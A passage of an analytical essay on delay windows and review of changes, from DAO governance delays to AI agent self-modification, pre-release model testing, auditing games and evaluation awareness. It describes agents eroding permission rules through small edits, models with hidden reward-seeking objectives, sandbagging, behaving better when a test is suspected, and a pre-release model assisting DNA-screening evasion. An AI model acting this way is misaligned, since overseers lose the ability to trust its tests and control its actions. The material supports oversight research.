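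On October 2, 2026, the council went further and stopped developers from activating new Stylus programs, though existing ones kept working. It changed one setting to raise the activation fee to an impossible level. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reported that the council acted because AI-assisted attacks were becoming more sophisticated. The known bugs threatened to slow or halt the network, but nobody had found one that could be used to steal users' money.

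This measure is fairly mild, but it has no end date. The foundation said it would discuss with the DAO when and how to lift it. Emergencies like this one will probably become more common as AI makes flaws easier to find. A council that responds to each with an open-ended block could gradually take over many decisions that belong to voters.

### MakerDAO kept adjusting the delay itself

MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues a digital currency backed by collateral. At first, it had no delay on approved changes. The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020) reported that voters rejected a proposed 24-hour delay in early 2020. Mariano Conti, MakerDAO's head of smart contracts, said the engineers had thought a bug in the new system much more likely than a hostile vote. In the formula's terms, they believed rh was large and p was small.

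By March 2020, MakerDAO's delay was 24 hours. Days after a crash in cryptocurrency prices, *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed cutting it to 4 hours. In October, another vote, also titled *Executive Vote* (2020), proposed raising it from 12 hours to 72 because of concern about flash loans. A year and a half later, an attacker used a flash loan to take over Beanstalk.

The next crisis showed the weakness of adjusting the delay to fit events. On March 11, 2023, USDC, a digital dollar that backed much of MakerDAO's currency, fell well below one dollar. MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) proposed new fees and debt limits, along with a cut in the delay from 48 hours to 16. But most of these changes, including the cut itself, had to wait out the existing 48 hours. By March 13, the earliest they could take effect, USDC had largely recovered.

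Requiring a wait before a shorter delay takes effect stops an attacker with enough votes from shortening the delay instantly and then passing anything. But it means a group can't shorten its delay in time for the emergency that prompted the change. The shorter delay helps only with later problems, and until someone lengthens it again, it also helps an attacker.

The 2023 proposal called the cut temporary but set no end date. Sixteen days later, voters were considering MakerDAO's *Increase the GSM Delay to 48 Hours* (2023). In March 2024 the delay was 16 hours, and MakerDAO's *Increase the GSM Pause Delay* (2024) proposed raising it to 30. In April 2025 it was 18 hours, and a poll recorded by MakerDAO (2025) proposed returning it to 48. If the 2023 cut had expired automatically after a week, restoring the delay would not have required a vote.

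MakerDAO also built exceptions for particular tasks. *GSM Pause Delay*, in its manual, mentions a "dark spell", which repairs a critical flaw without revealing the details during the delay. Cancelling an approved change needs no delay. Modules described in Sky's *Security Mechanisms* can change some settings immediately, but only within limits that voters have already approved through the slower process. Setting these limits in advance avoids arguments during a crisis about what the emergency power covers, but it works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw.

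### Fast to stop, slow to start?

Many of these designs follow the principle that stopping something should be faster than starting it. ENS's council can only cancel changes. ChainSecurity's *Sky SPBEAMModule Audit* describes a contract that can skip the usual delay to halt the module that sets Sky's interest rates, but can't set a rate itself. This makes sense because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken upgrade, and the people in charge can reverse the pause.

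Some pauses harm users, though. If a lending program stops accepting payments while prices fall, borrowers can't add collateral and may lose what they have already put up. In October 2026 Arbitrum's council also installed a safeguard that pauses settlement on Ethereum if the network accepts two contradictory answers as valid. This could prevent a large theft, but if it triggers, withdrawals will have to wait until the council installs a repair.

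A pause that leaves withdrawals open has the opposite problem, because a thief can withdraw too. At Compound, the funds were lost through claims. Freezing one address, as Arbitrum did, avoids this if the thief is correctly identified, but it requires much more power than a general pause.

Some emergency stops are permanent. At MakerDAO, holders of 50,000 voting tokens could shut down the entire program at any time without waiting. This power protects a minority against a hostile majority, but it is a poor response to a threat that might be a false alarm.

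An attacker can also abuse a power to pause if voters can use it instantly and the attacker can acquire votes just as quickly. MakerDAO once let its voters freeze, with no delay, the prices it used to value collateral. Someone with borrowed votes could have frozen them and then traded against the outdated prices. In October 2020, MakerDAO responded to the risk of flash loans by proposing to remove this power and lengthen the delay.

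A council could also pause a program to hurt a competitor or extract a concession, and then keep renewing the pause. One remedy is to let the council pause a program for a few days on its own authority and require a different body to approve any extension. The council also shouldn't be able to end one pause and immediately begin another on the same grounds.

### Pausing and rolling back an AI system

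Tools that delay new software packages can make an exception for security updates, and one proposal for AI developers to file hashes of their models has an emergency clause. If people discover a way to make a chatbot give instructions for a dangerous weapon, the developer shouldn't have to wait two weeks to block it, but it may not need to rush out new weights either. It could switch off the affected feature, add a filter, or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights).

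Returning to an earlier checkpoint carries risks even though reviewers have already examined it. It could bring back a fault that the newer model had fixed. The old model may also misread memory files or rely on tools that have changed since. And an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. A developer can reduce these risks by choosing a fallback version in advance, testing it regularly with current software, and giving agents a safe way to finish or undo a task.

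It can also be hard to tell stopping from starting. Turning off an agent's activity log is technically a stop, and so is deleting the rule that makes the email agent ask before writing to a new address. Both leave the agent with fewer checks. A workable rule would let someone immediately reduce what the agent can do, but delay any change that reduces what people can see or prevent.

The agent may also report the emergency itself. Say the email agent's owner is traveling, and the agent detects that a criminal is sending fake invoices in the owner's name. It proposes deleting the rule about new addresses so that it can warn every recipient immediately. The danger may be real, but a manipulated agent could make the same claim. The agent could instead stop all outgoing payments on its own authority and alert the owner and a backup contact. Either of them could approve one fixed warning to a list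 of recipients, and the rule would stay in force for the full seven days.

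## Which changes to an AI system should have to wait?

A rule that delays every change is simple because nobody has to decide which changes matter. It suits a smart contract that its developers upgrade a few times a year. But an AI agent may revise its own notes and instructions many times a day, so a long delay could leave hundreds of changes waiting at once.

### Forty edits a day

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the number waiting. If changes arrive at an average rate λ and each waits for an average time W, the average number in the queue is

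L = λ × W

An agent that proposes 40 edits a day under a 14-day delay has 40 × 14 = 560 edits pending after the first two weeks. Agents can easily propose this many edits. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents proposed 2,306 new rules for themselves over 16 test runs, or about 144 per run.

Even if somebody could read them all, the edits would be out of date by the time they took effect. An agent writes and tests an edit on the version running that day, but the 560 edits ahead of it take effect first. If each of those has a 0.5% chance of touching something the new edit relies on, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.995⁵⁶⁰, or about 94%. Even if the chance per edit is only 0.1%, the chance of a conflict is about 43%.

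The agent could write each edit for the version expected in two weeks, assuming every queued edit takes effect. But cancelling one edit might then break dozens that depend on it, which would make reviewers reluctant to cancel anything.

Releasing edits in batches helps. The agent collects two weeks of edits in a test copy, and the software announces the result as one new version. With a release every 14 days and a 14-day delay, only one release is pending at a time, and reviewers can test it exactly as it will run. However, an edit waits 21 days on average, including a week for its batch to fill, and one bad edit can hold up 559 others. That may be acceptable for a new way of handling complaints, but not for a client's new office address that the agent needs by tomorrow.

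### Small, readable edits can have large effects

It's tempting to exempt notes and instructions, which people can read and restore, and to delay only changes to the model's weights. Tallam offers a reason for caution in a framework called layered mutability. It divides a persistent agent, one that keeps its memory between tasks, into five layers and scores how hard each is to oversee:

score = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

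Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe a change. Each runs from 0 to 1. The inputs are Tallam's illustrative values, so only the rough order of the scores is meaningful.

| Layer | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's basic knowledge and abilities | 0.07 |
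| Post-training alignment | Trained habits, such as refusing dangerous requests | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | The agent's description of itself, as in SOUL.md | 0.02 |
| Memory | What the agent has stored from earlier work | 0.61 |
| Weight modification | Further training while the agent is in use | 0.90 |

The self-narrative gets the lowest score because it is the easiest layer to read and restore, even though it changes most often. But the effects of an edit can spread to other layers. An agent told to be decisive may notice and remember different things, and if its developers later train it on those records, the habit becomes part of its weights. Tallam notes that trained safety habits usually outweigh a line of text, though this could change once an agent can modify its own weights.

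Restoring the text may not undo all of this. In a small experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that stressed caution, then replaced it with one that stressed quick decisions. The agent built up memories under the new description before Tallam restored the old one. Another model rated the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as what to do about an odd payment request, from 1 to 7 for how closely they matched the decisive style. The average was 2.0 at first, 7.0 under the new description and 5.4 after the reversal. The share of the shift that survived was

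(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

However, the memories came from conversations where users asked for speed. One message asked the agent to remember that the team cared more about momentum than completeness. A cautious agent might also have stored and followed that request, but Tallam didn't test one. In a follow-up with two other models, answers after the reversal still differed in meaning from the originals by almost 80% as much as they had under the edit. That test used 50 stock questions and answers as the memory, and Tallam acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of giving a model any extra text.

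The mechanism is plausible and matters for deciding what counts as reversible, though nobody knows how strong it is. Tallam rates the reversibility of the self-narrative at 0.95. If two-thirds of the effect usually survived a reversal, 0.32 would be fairer, and the layer's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.32.

A developer could label every memory with the version of the instructions in force when the agent stored it. Cancelling an edit would then also set aside the memories stored under it. Some of these would contain useful facts, such as the client's new address, and somebody would have to pick those out. That is much easier with an hour of memories than with a month of them, which is a reason to delay even some edits that look easy to undo.

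### Fixing one problem and causing another

The agents that Tayebati and colleagues studied could write rules for themselves, but separate software decided which ones they kept. When an agent's scores stalled or dropped during a task, the software recorded the failure and the agent wrote a rule to prevent it. Where it could, the software then tested the rule by applying it in replays of up to three earlier failures and up to two "protected" sessions, in which the agent had scored well on some measure. To pass, a rule had to raise the score that had prompted it by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one of the failures, without lowering any score in any replayed session by 0.05 or more.

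The researchers tried this with four models on everyday apps, command-line work and customer service. Based on replays, the software accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem they were written for but made something else worse.

In all, 631 accepted rules each fixed the problem it was meant to fix, but a third of them damaged something that had been working. A reviewer who checked only whether each rule did what the agent intended would have approved all 631.

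The true share could be higher, because two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does. It could also be lower, because models can behave differently from run to run and one small drop on one score was enough for rejection. The researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Agents with the software did better than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't run a version in which agents kept every rule, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the checking.

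Testing rules one at a time didn't always ensure that the whole set worked well. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked on the everyday apps, it at first scored 0.017 higher than the same model without the software. By the last quarter of the tasks, it scored 0.016 lower, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed its own test, but the rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. The other four configurations with comparable data showed no statistically clear decline.

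The software had a test for the whole set of rules, but the test replayed only recorded failures and checked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single session. It could not detect a small loss spread across many tasks.

A similar problem appeared in *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly edited the prompts, tools and control software of another agent. A critic, also run by Opus, reviewed each edit. An automatic check then rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved.

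One test simulated customer service for a telecom company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Opus added a reminder to the agent's instructions five rounds in a row. The agent's compliance with company rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7%. The critic identified all five edits as the same kind, but it approved a sixth because its predictions had mostly been right. Compliance then fell 14 percentage points, to 80.7%, as the reminders conflicted with one another. A different kind of edit then replaced the reminders, and performance had recovered two rounds after the drop.

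The automatic check missed the earlier damage because it gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted one success as a pass. If the agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, it passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose an edit lowers p from 95% to 90%. The agent's chance of passing falls from 99.8% to 99%, which nobody would notice. After five edits of that size, p is 70%, but the agent still passes 91% of the time.

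The telecom result is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate a failure. The same study also found a longer decline that is harder to dismiss. On 103 research questions, with GPT-5.4 as the agent, the score of a single evolving setup peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and fell to 49.5% by round 15. When the system kept separate setups for different groups of questions, it reached 87.4% and stayed there. Chen and colleagues measured all these scores on the same tasks they used to choose the edits, so agents might do worse on new tasks.

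Both studies measured how well agents did their jobs, so an edit that made an agent faster and less likely to ask permission could have passed either set of checks.

### Reviewing the total change

A reviewer therefore needs to check how much the agent has changed since its last full review. If a check compares each version with the previous one and allows any drop in score smaller than 0.05, ten edits could lower the score by almost 0.5 and still pass. If the check always compares against the same reviewed version, the total drop must stay below 0.05. In the telecom test, a comparison with the best earlier version would have shown a drop of more than five points before the sixth reminder was added.

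The reference version should change only after a full review, not whenever an edit passes. The software could require a review after a certain number of edits, after a month, or when the agent's behavior has shifted by a set amount. Tallam likewise recommends alerts for cumulative drift, because each update may look reasonable on its own.

Reviewers need to run both versions on the same cases as well as compare their text, because 70 individually sensible rules can still add up to a worse agent. The cases need to include some that the agent has never used to improve itself. The European Union's Joint Research Centre has described ways to measure changes in a model's abilities or individual answers, which regulators could use to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one.

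Many differences between versions will be intended, so a rule triggered by any change in behavior would be useless. The test should focus on behavior the owner wants to keep fixed, such as when the agent asks permission, and allow its writing style to change.

A cumulative test also doesn't show which edit caused the problem. If the software has kept every version, reviewers can test the one halfway through the series, then keep halving the range that contains the problem, which takes about six tests for 64 edits. This finds the edit at which the problem first appeared, though the cause may be its combination with an earlier one. The method works less well if the decline is gradual. Reviewers may then do better to return to the reference version and add back only the edits they need.

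### What regulators count as a change

Medical devices and cars also receive software updates after they are sold, and regulators have had to decide which updates need a fresh look.

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission, so they don't have to wait for FDA review. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every quarter and release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the authorized one.

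The FDA has a true veto window for some changes to how companies manufacture high-risk devices. The company sends a notice, and 30 days later it can distribute devices made the new way unless the FDA has told it that the notice is inadequate. The 30-day track for drugs works much the same way. A veto window makes sense when a change is supposed to leave the product as it was, because the company can check the finished item against an existing specification, but retraining an AI model is meant to change the product.

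The EU's AI Act sets no fixed delay for changes. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the test is whether a change is a "substantial modification". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the definition, which covers a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

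A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 43* contains an exemption that resembles the FDA's plans. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The new assessment can also be limited, since under the same article providers assess their own systems, with no outside body involved, for most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and education.

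*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, shows how hard it is to tell which changes are substantial modifications. Its example is a retailer with an AI system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to decide promotions and has it analyze videos of the candidates, that is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed for an interview, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model, though any of these could change who gets hired.

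CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and worked examples. Companies that would benefit from clear rules, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which its analysis appeared. CERRE points out that providers choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider that listed almost every conceivable change could avoid a second assessment for years, unless authorities insisted on specific limits and tests.

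Even a well-planned change to one system can cause harm through another. In another of CERRE's invented cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them for problems afterward. The second system sets its alarms partly by the first one's scores. An update covered by an approved plan makes the risk scores more accurate, but the alarm system, which nobody has changed, is still calibrated to the old scores and may now miss patients.

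Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable. Agents that adapt as they work don't fit these assumptions well. A general-purpose assistant may also have no initial assessment to compare changes against, because it wasn't high-risk when its provider released it.

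The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the EU's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It does not change Article 43's rule on substantial modifications. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

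UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, requires car manufacturers to check whether each software update affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the authority must extend the approval or grant a new one before the update goes out. Manufacturers can release other updates themselves, using an update process that the authority has certified for up to three years. They must also check each update against the last known hardware and software of the cars that will receive it. A similar check on an AI agent's edits, just before they take effect, would catch many that became outdated while waiting.

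| Rule | Changes it covers | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Those described in an authorized plan | The maker's own tests, as set out in the plan |
| FDA 30-day notice | Certain changes to how a device is made | 30 days pass without an FDA objection |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | A new assessment, often by the provider itself |
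| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that affect approved parts of a vehicle | The authority extends or renews its approval |

Under all four rules, the company is the first to decide which category a change belongs to. This saves regulators a lot of work, but a company that misjudges or misdescribes a change can skip the review. The equivalent for an agent that edits itself would be to let it choose whether its own edits have to wait. Software that the agent can't alter should make that choice, and it should use the stricter category when the correct one is unclear.

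### Three tiers for the email agent

The agent that manages someone's email could work under a rule with three tiers.

| Tier | Changes | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Those the owner can fully undo and that loosen no check on the agent | The software makes the change and logs it |
| Delayed | Other changes to readable instructions or code | The change takes effect after seven days unless the owner objects |
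| Approval | New tools or powers, new weights, and changes to the tiers themselves | Nothing happens until the owner agrees |

Deleting the line about new addresses would still take seven days, because the owner can understand that edit in a few seconds. A company that builds frontier models would need a different trigger, such as how capable a new model is.

If the agent proposes 40 changes a day, perhaps 35 are notes that take effect immediately, four are delayed and one needs approval. With a seven-day delay, the delayed queue holds 4 × 7 = 28 changes, by Little's law. If the owner takes two days to answer each approval request, two more changes are waiting for approval. These 30 pending changes still mean a lot of email for the owner, but they are far fewer than 560.

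A memory note such as "Priya prefers short replies" can take effect immediately, because little depends on it and the owner can delete it later. The note "The owner is happy for me to write to anyone at Priya's company" is in the same file, but it loosens the rule about new addresses. Sorting changes by file would miss this difference.

The safest solution is to put the check in the mail software, which would hold any message to a new address whatever the agent's notes contain. But software can't enforce every instruction this way. If the owner has told the agent to be tactful with a client who is getting divorced, no program can reliably detect whether a new note undermines that instruction. Notes that look like instructions should therefore go in the delayed tier, and the owner should get a weekly summary of the rest.

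Suppose the agent asks for permission to pay invoices. The owner should have to approve this, because money from a mistaken payment may never be recovered and a week of silence might mean only that the owner was on vacation. The request should show everything the agent can already do, since reading invoices from strangers is fairly harmless until the agent can also pay them. The owner might allow payments of up to $50 to existing suppliers for 30 days. The agent could give up the permission at any time without waiting.

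Fine-tuning, meaning further training of the underlying model, might use the owner's old emails to improve the agent's style. The owner can't read the new weights, so for a week the software could give every incoming message to both the old and new models, send only the old model's replies, and show the owner where the two differ. The owner would then approve or reject the new model, and the software would keep the old one in case of trouble.

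If the owner wants a new fine-tune every month, approving each one would become a chore. The owner could instead approve an FDA-style plan that fixes the kind of training data and the tests every new model has to pass. Each fine-tune within the plan would move to the delayed tier, and anything outside it would still need approval.

A series of small edits is the hardest case. Under the original instruction, the agent must ask the owner before it writes to any new address. The first edit makes an exception for companies the owner already deals with, and the second for anyone copied on an earlier message. The third lets the agent combine its requests into one daily list. The fourth lets it send the messages if the owner hasn't answered by evening. Each edit waits seven days, and each seems a reasonable way to bother the owner less. After about a month, the agent can write to strangers whenever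 the owner doesn't answer by evening.

To prevent this, the software should keep the last version of the line that the owner approved and show it beside every proposed edit. An edit that takes effect because the owner didn't object shouldn't replace that version. The third edit to a line since its last approval would need the owner's explicit approval, as would any edit made more than 30 days after the last full review. In this example, the owner would have to look at the original line and all three exceptions together before the agent could begin asking only once a day.

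An agent could get around a limit on edits to one line, even unintentionally, by spreading the edits across several files. The software could also run the agent on 50 invented messages that call for writing to a new address. If the approved version always asked first and the current one fails to ask even once, the next edit would need approval. This test would have about a 92% chance of catching an agent that skips the question 5% of the time, but only a 39% chance if the agent skips it 1% of the time.

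## Can reviewers find a fault before the window closes?

The tests proposed for the email agent would take minutes to run. Most reviews are more open-ended, because nobody knows in advance where a fault is or whether there is one. The chance of stopping a bad change depends on how long reviewers take to find the fault compared with the length of the delay. Some of the best records of these search times come from software packages.

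A package is a piece of code that many programs share. Developers download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Many use tools that switch to each new version as soon as it appears. A package cooldown makes those tools ignore a release until it is a few days old.

### Three days for a new package

In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into revealing login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The added code changed cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any web app that loaded it. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the altered versions were online for about two hours before npm removed them.

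An automatic update tool can install a bad release within two hours. GitHub's tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days after a release before proposing it to developers. The wait doesn't apply to security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). An attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a release urgent, because Dependabot proposes a security update only when an advisory lists a flaw in the version a project already uses.

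In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, Jurković (2026) found that the malicious versions of five hijacked packages from 2026 stayed up for between 42 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have kept out all five. Without a wait, the harm started almost at once. In the attack on axios, a package for sending web requests, one security company saw its first infection 89 seconds after publication.

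Jurković's company holds new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. In the first twelve days, its system refused 71 downloads, and all the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases. These refusals are a minor inconvenience for a company that can keep using last week's version.

Proof of origin would not have exposed two of the five attacks, because the malicious versions of TanStack and keyv came from those projects' own release systems, with valid records of where they had been built. Like the hash of a model file, such a record identifies a version but can't show that it is safe.

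These cases make detection look faster than it usually is. They involve popular packages, and Jurković chose attacks with a well-documented timeline. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) covered a wider range of malicious packages and found that they were available for an average of 209 days, with a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found 339 new malicious packages, a fifth of which had been online for more than 400 days.

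Detection has probably improved since then. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a system that collects public threat reports, which identified about 4,500 malicious npm packages and 549 on PyPI on the day of their release. But some malicious packages still last for years. According to *CHASE* (2026), one that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. A three-day wait defends well against attacks on famous packages, which many people watch, but much less well against malicious code in obscure packages that nobody examines.

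### If everyone waits, who finds the fault?

A cooldown looks like free riding, because people who wait are protected by those who install the release first and notice the harm. If everyone waited three days, a bad release might go unnoticed for three days and then infect everyone at once.

The usual reply is that security companies scan new releases immediately, whether or not anybody has installed them. In the TanStack attack, one such company, StepSecurity, reported a problem 26 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. Users still help find faults, though. In the attack on lightning, a package for training AI models, the project's community reported the problem.

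A small model shows how much depends on the scanners. Suppose that reports from users would expose a malicious release after 6 hours on average if nobody waited, and that scanners working alone would take 3 hours. Suppose also that each is equally likely to find it in any hour. If a share w of users wait, the average time to discovery in hours is

1 / [1/3 + (1 − w)/6]

| Share of users who wait | Average time with scanners | Average time without scanners |
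|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 2.9 hours | 60 hours |
| All | 3 hours | Never, until the wait ends |

With scanners, universal waiting adds a delay of one hour. Without scanners, if 90% of users wait, a malicious release has a 30% chance of going undetected through a three-day cooldown. These figures are invented, but they show why the objection is weak for packages and could be strong elsewhere.

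Scanning also takes little of a reviewer's time. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a system that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and wrongly flagged about 2 others, so a person could check a day's results quickly. Those figures don't measure how many malicious packages it missed.

Attackers can adapt to the wait. Some of the malware in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* contained "logic bombs", code that does nothing until a condition is met. If most tools wait three days, an attacker can set the code to start on the fourth. A scanner may still detect the malicious code before it runs, so the attacker also has to disguise it. GitHub acknowledges that its cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a package's own maintainer.

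### How long do outside testers get?

A scanner can look for code that sends passwords to an unknown server. It has no such pattern to look for in model weights, so testers have to run the model and study what it does.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a standard for how long safety testing should take: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes this standard and lists the testing times that companies and testers have disclosed. Its author compiled the list with Claude and spot-checked it.

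Three testers appear often in these records. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for several kinds of risk. SecureBio tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and published its latest results in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model and release date | Tester | Time the tester had |
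|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

None of these reviews lasted 20 business days (four weeks). The review of GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version on July 10, 2025, 20 weekdays before release, and spent about three weeks on its evaluation. Many companies and testers don't disclose how long their reviews take, so the ones in the table may not be typical.

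METR's access to GPT-5 helped as much as the extra time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A tester who could only send the model messages would have had neither the written reasoning nor OpenAI's answers, even after six months.

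The evaluator Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time. Under a rule that silence counts as consent, the missing assessment would have counted in the model's favor.

SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a tester can do in a few days when its tests are already built. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested the same way, refused only 2.1%.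 After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them and released the model on November 17. The flaw was in a backup layer of protection, since the model had blocked these requests throughout when its normal safeguards were on.

But the repair changed the model during the review. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6, a week before its final report. Developers would be tempted to leave small flaws unfixed if every repair restarted a 20-day clock, but if no repair did, a developer could have one model reviewed and release another. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the full set of tests on the repaired version and restart the clock only if other results have changed too.

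Even reviewers with good access may not reach a clear answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning, but METR (2026) reported that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behavior. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before publication, because METR had seen confidential information. This makes it harder for outsiders to know whether a tester found something it couldn't report.

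All these reviews took place before public release, but a company may already be using the model by then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that employees could misuse such a model, thieves could steal it, or it could pursue its own goals inside the company. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. If a veto window opens only when the company is ready to sell the model, it opens after some of these risks have begun.

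### Audits with a planted fault

Ordinary testing can't show how many faults the testers missed, because nobody has a full list of them. In an auditing game, the organizers plant a fault and ask people who don't know what it is to find it, so they can tell whether it was missed.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in AI training, even where those judges were wrong. For instance, the model learned that the judges overrated recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

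Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and all four knew that the model might have a hidden fault. Still, the result suggests that access mattered more than time. Marks and colleagues had created the fault partly by training the model on documents about the judges' errors, so a team with the training data could search for those documents. A model that developed a fault by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

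A later game dealt with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. AISI evaluated ten detection methods and published the results in December 2025 as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and a second group tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Some models imitated a weaker model's answers so well that their own answers didn't reveal the sandbagging.

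Training a sandbagging model on correct answers brought out its hidden ability. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Such training can still help a reviewer decide whether to block a release, because any dangerous ability it brings out is relevant whether or not the model was hiding it.

### A model that suspects a test

In these games, people had built the deception into the model. Current models may also behave differently in tests even when nobody planned it, because they can often detect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

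A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring how such suspicion affects behavior. Using tools that examine the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped some choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

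The size of that effect matters a great deal to a reviewer with a deadline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but recognizes a share a of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The chance that n tests will reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − a))ⁿ

| Share of tests the model recognizes and passes | 500 tests | 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
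| 43% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 96% | 18% | 86% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The 96% row is a pessimistic reading of AISI's finding because it assumes that the model behaves better whenever it has any suspicion that it is being tested. Even then, a tester with time to run ten times as many tests would recover most of the lost chance of detection. But extra time won't help if the model recognizes every test.

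Testers then need either test scenarios that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work or evidence that doesn't depend on staged tests. A developer could replay real tasks from its own staff, with their permission, and compare the new model's behavior with the old one's. It could also search the records of early internal use, provided that access to the model during that time was limited enough to contain any harm.

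### More changes than people can read

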